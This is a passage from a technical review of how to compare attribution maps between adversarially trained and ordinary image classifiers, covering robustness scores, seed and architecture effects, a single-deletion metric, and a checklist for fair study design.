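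Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that existing scores mix the stability of the attribution method with the robustness of the model. Their alternative, Output Similarity-based Robustness, compares maps only between images that the network treats alike. An image x̃ counts as similar to x if

|F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖₂ ≤ ρ,

where F is the score of the predicted class before softmax. The measure is the average distance between the two maps over such images. To produce them, Kiourti and colleagues trained a small image generator for each test image. Simply adding noise worked poorly: in one example, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per value changed the label about half the time, and raising the limit to 0.06 changed it 85% of the time.

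The study tested several attribution methods on well-trained networks and on networks trained for only one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the well-trained network had an accuracy of 83.9% and the briefly trained one 56.9%. By ordinary sensitivity, Integrated Gradients was the least stable method on the well-trained network but the fourth most stable on the briefly trained one. Under the new measure, the methods ranked in the same order on both networks, and the same was true on handwritten digits and chest X-rays.

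We would hope for this consistency in a measure of the attribution method alone, but it doesn't prove that the measure is right, since a method may really be more stable on one network than on another. Kiourti and colleagues also varied the length of training, not whether it was adversarial, so their experiments don't show how the measure behaves when comparing adversarially trained networks with normally trained ones.

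The new measure still depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every score halves the gradient map and therefore the distance between any two images' maps, which makes a fixed δ twice as permissive. Robust training often shrinks gradients, so it could make maps appear more stable even if they would vary just as much after rescaling for display. Scaling every map to the same total size before measuring distances avoids part of this problem.

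Stability is also weak evidence that a map is informative. In Kiourti and colleagues' experiments, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was the second most stable method but did worst on a test of faithfulness. Nishankar and colleagues found something similar for attention rollout, which traces how a transformer combines parts of an image. On a standard vision transformer, it had the lowest sensitivity of any method (0.090), but its pointing-game score of 0.64 was barely above the 0.61 measured for a random point.

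A few images can also dominate an average sensitivity. When Nishankar and colleagues rechecked Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, on 100 images with the same transformer, its median sensitivity was 2.0 but its mean was 18.1, because some images had extremely high values, up to 523. A difference in means between a robust and an ordinary network could come from a few such images.

### Training budgets, random seeds and architectures

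Two adversarially trained networks can produce quite different attribution maps. Margeloiu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 2,400 photographs of three kinds of skin lesion, with ℓ2 budgets ranging from 0.5 to 9. For one photograph, the gradient map highlighted mostly hairs at a budget of 1 and moved to the lesion as the budget grew. Budgets between 3 and 5 usually gave the clearest maps, while budgets of 8 or more gave very noisy ones. The best budget varied with the image and the attribution method. Among the examples shown, Grad-CAM looked best at 1.5, and a method that covers parts of the image at 4.5.

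Changing only the random seed, which set the order of the training images, also changed the maps noticeably. Comparing one map from an ordinary network with one from an adversarially trained network is therefore weak evidence about the effect of adversarial training, because some of the difference might appear between two networks trained the same way. Margeloiu and colleagues judged all of this by eye on a few images, so their study doesn't measure the average size of the effects.

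The architecture matters as well. Nishankar and colleagues ranked attribution methods by pointing-game score on each of eight networks, including a ResNet-50 and several kinds of transformer. The rank correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Grad-CAM ranked first on the ResNet-50 but last on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer whose simplified attention mechanism spreads information across the whole image. A robustness result based on Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet-50 may therefore not hold for transformers. The eight networks also differed in size, so the study can't fully separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

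Sometimes a score can't detect a difference. Nishankar and colleagues also used faithfulness correlation, which hides random sets of pixels and checks whether the output falls more when the hidden pixels have higher attribution. The averages for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while results for single images typically varied by more than 0.2 in either direction. A statistical test found no sign that the methods differed (p = 0.57). They used only 20 sets of pixels per image, and more might have helped. Such a score could fail to show a difference between robust and ordinary networks even if one existed.

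### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse and colleagues designed the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) to compare maps from different networks. It measures whether a map correctly ranks the parts of an image by importance.

1. Fine-tune the network on images in which half have one randomly chosen patch replaced by a constant value. The other half stay complete, so both kinds of picture are familiar.
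2. Divide each test image into 16 patches.
3. Remove each patch in turn and record how far the score of the correct class falls, using the score before softmax.
4. Add up the attribution values within each patch of the original image's map.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the falls in the score and the attribution totals, and average it over all test images.

A perfect ranking scores 1, a completely reversed one scores −1, and a random one scores about 0. In a simplified example with four patches, the map puts the two most important patches in the wrong order:

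| Patch | Fall in score | Attribution total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| D | −0.1 | 0.05 |

The rank correlation is 0.8. Halving the network's scores would change the falls to 1.5, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.05 but keep their order, so the correlation would still be 0.8. Using ranks therefore removes the distortion that affected Deletion and Insertion in the two-model example.

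Fine-tuning on images with missing patches makes such images less unfamiliar to the network. When Hesse and colleagues removed the most damaging patch from each image, fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 41.94% to 53.97%. On complete images, it raised accuracy from 76.12% to 76.92%. The choice of which patch to remove during training doesn't depend on the image or its label, so the missing patch's position and shape can't reveal the class. The tester also needs only one fine-tuned network for all attribution methods.

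The ranking of the methods changed fairly little with the details of the setup. Rankings with 16 patches correlated at 0.93 with rankings from 4 patches and at 0.90 with rankings from 64. Replacing the constant with random values or a blurred image gave correlations of 0.99 and 0.96, respectively, and repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds gave at least 0.996. This is compatible with Margeloiu and colleagues' finding that maps vary with the seed, because a method's average quality over many images can stay the same while individual maps change.

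With 16 patches, each patch covers 56 by 56 pixels of a standard image, so a map that traces a dog's ear and one that puts a blob on it can get the same score. The score therefore can't test the fine outlines that first drew attention to robust networks. It is also based on removing only one patch at a time. If a network can recognise a dog from either ear, removing one changes little, so both count as unimportant even though removing both would change the answer.

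A test that removes one area of an image at a time gives an advantage to networks that add up evidence from separate areas. BagNet-33, which classifies images from small local regions, scored 0.797, while the best general-purpose attribution method on an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.25. BagNet's maps may be better explanations, but the test also suits its design.

Fine-tuning is a bigger problem for adversarially trained networks. Hesse and colleagues checked that fine-tuned ordinary networks still behaved much like the originals. The average difference in confidence between the original and fine-tuned ResNet-50 was 0.049, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. But their main comparisons covered architecture, depth, width and other design choices, not adversarial training. Fine-tuning an adversarially trained network on ordinary images may make it less robust. It can also change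 the maps. When Margeloiu and colleagues fine-tuned the later layers of such a network without attacks, its maps became less noisy and its accuracy rose. A tester would therefore need to keep attacking the images during fine-tuning and measure robust accuracy again afterwards.

Accuracy is another possible confounder. Among Hesse and colleagues' networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower deletion scores. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, so an adversarially trained network might score better because of whatever causes this trade-off in ordinary networks.

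### Designing a fairer comparison

None of these problems makes a comparison impossible, but each calls for a decision before the tester looks at the maps.

1. **Establish the order of robustness.** State the norm and the range of budgets, and use several strong attacks, including one designed for any unusual training method. If the robustness curves cross, report the budgets at which each network is ahead.
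2. **Train comparable networks.** Use the same architecture and data, several random seeds and several adversarial budgets. Include an ordinary network with about the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained one, for example by training it on fewer images. Such a network will differ in other ways too, but it shows what might come from lower accuracy alone.
3. **Fix how the maps are made.** Use the same target class and resolution for every network, and spend the same effort on tuning each one. Decide also whether to keep negative values. Hesse and colleagues found that discarding the sign lowered the single-deletion score of the better methods but raised scores when many patches disappeared in sequence. Report each attribution method separately, since an average can hide opposite changes.
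4. **Test the scores themselves.** Divide all of a network's outputs by two and check that the score for its maps stays the same. Then replace the maps with random ones and with a blob in the centre. If the blob does as well as the real maps, the score can't show that robustness improved them.
5. **Use the same images for every network.** Report results separately for images that all the networks classify correctly and for the rest, along with the size of each group.
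6. **Count networks, not only images.** Thousands of images give a precise score for one network, but they don't show how much another training run would change it.

The single-deletion score is a reasonable main measure for such a study if the networks keep the same robustness ranking after fine-tuning. Localization within exact outlines can supplement it if the score of a random map is also reported. Deletion and Insertion are useful mainly for comparing attribution methods on the same network, because differences in confidence between networks don't arise there.

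Suppose such a study, with five seeds for each kind of training, found average single-deletion scores of 0.20 for ordinary networks, 0.27 for adversarially trained ones and 0.25 for ordinary networks matched to the adversarially trained ones in accuracy. Of the 0.07 difference between the first two scores, 0.05 could come from lower accuracy or something associated with it, leaving 0.02 that could be due to robustness. If scores typically varied by 0.03 between seeds, even that remainder would be uncertain.
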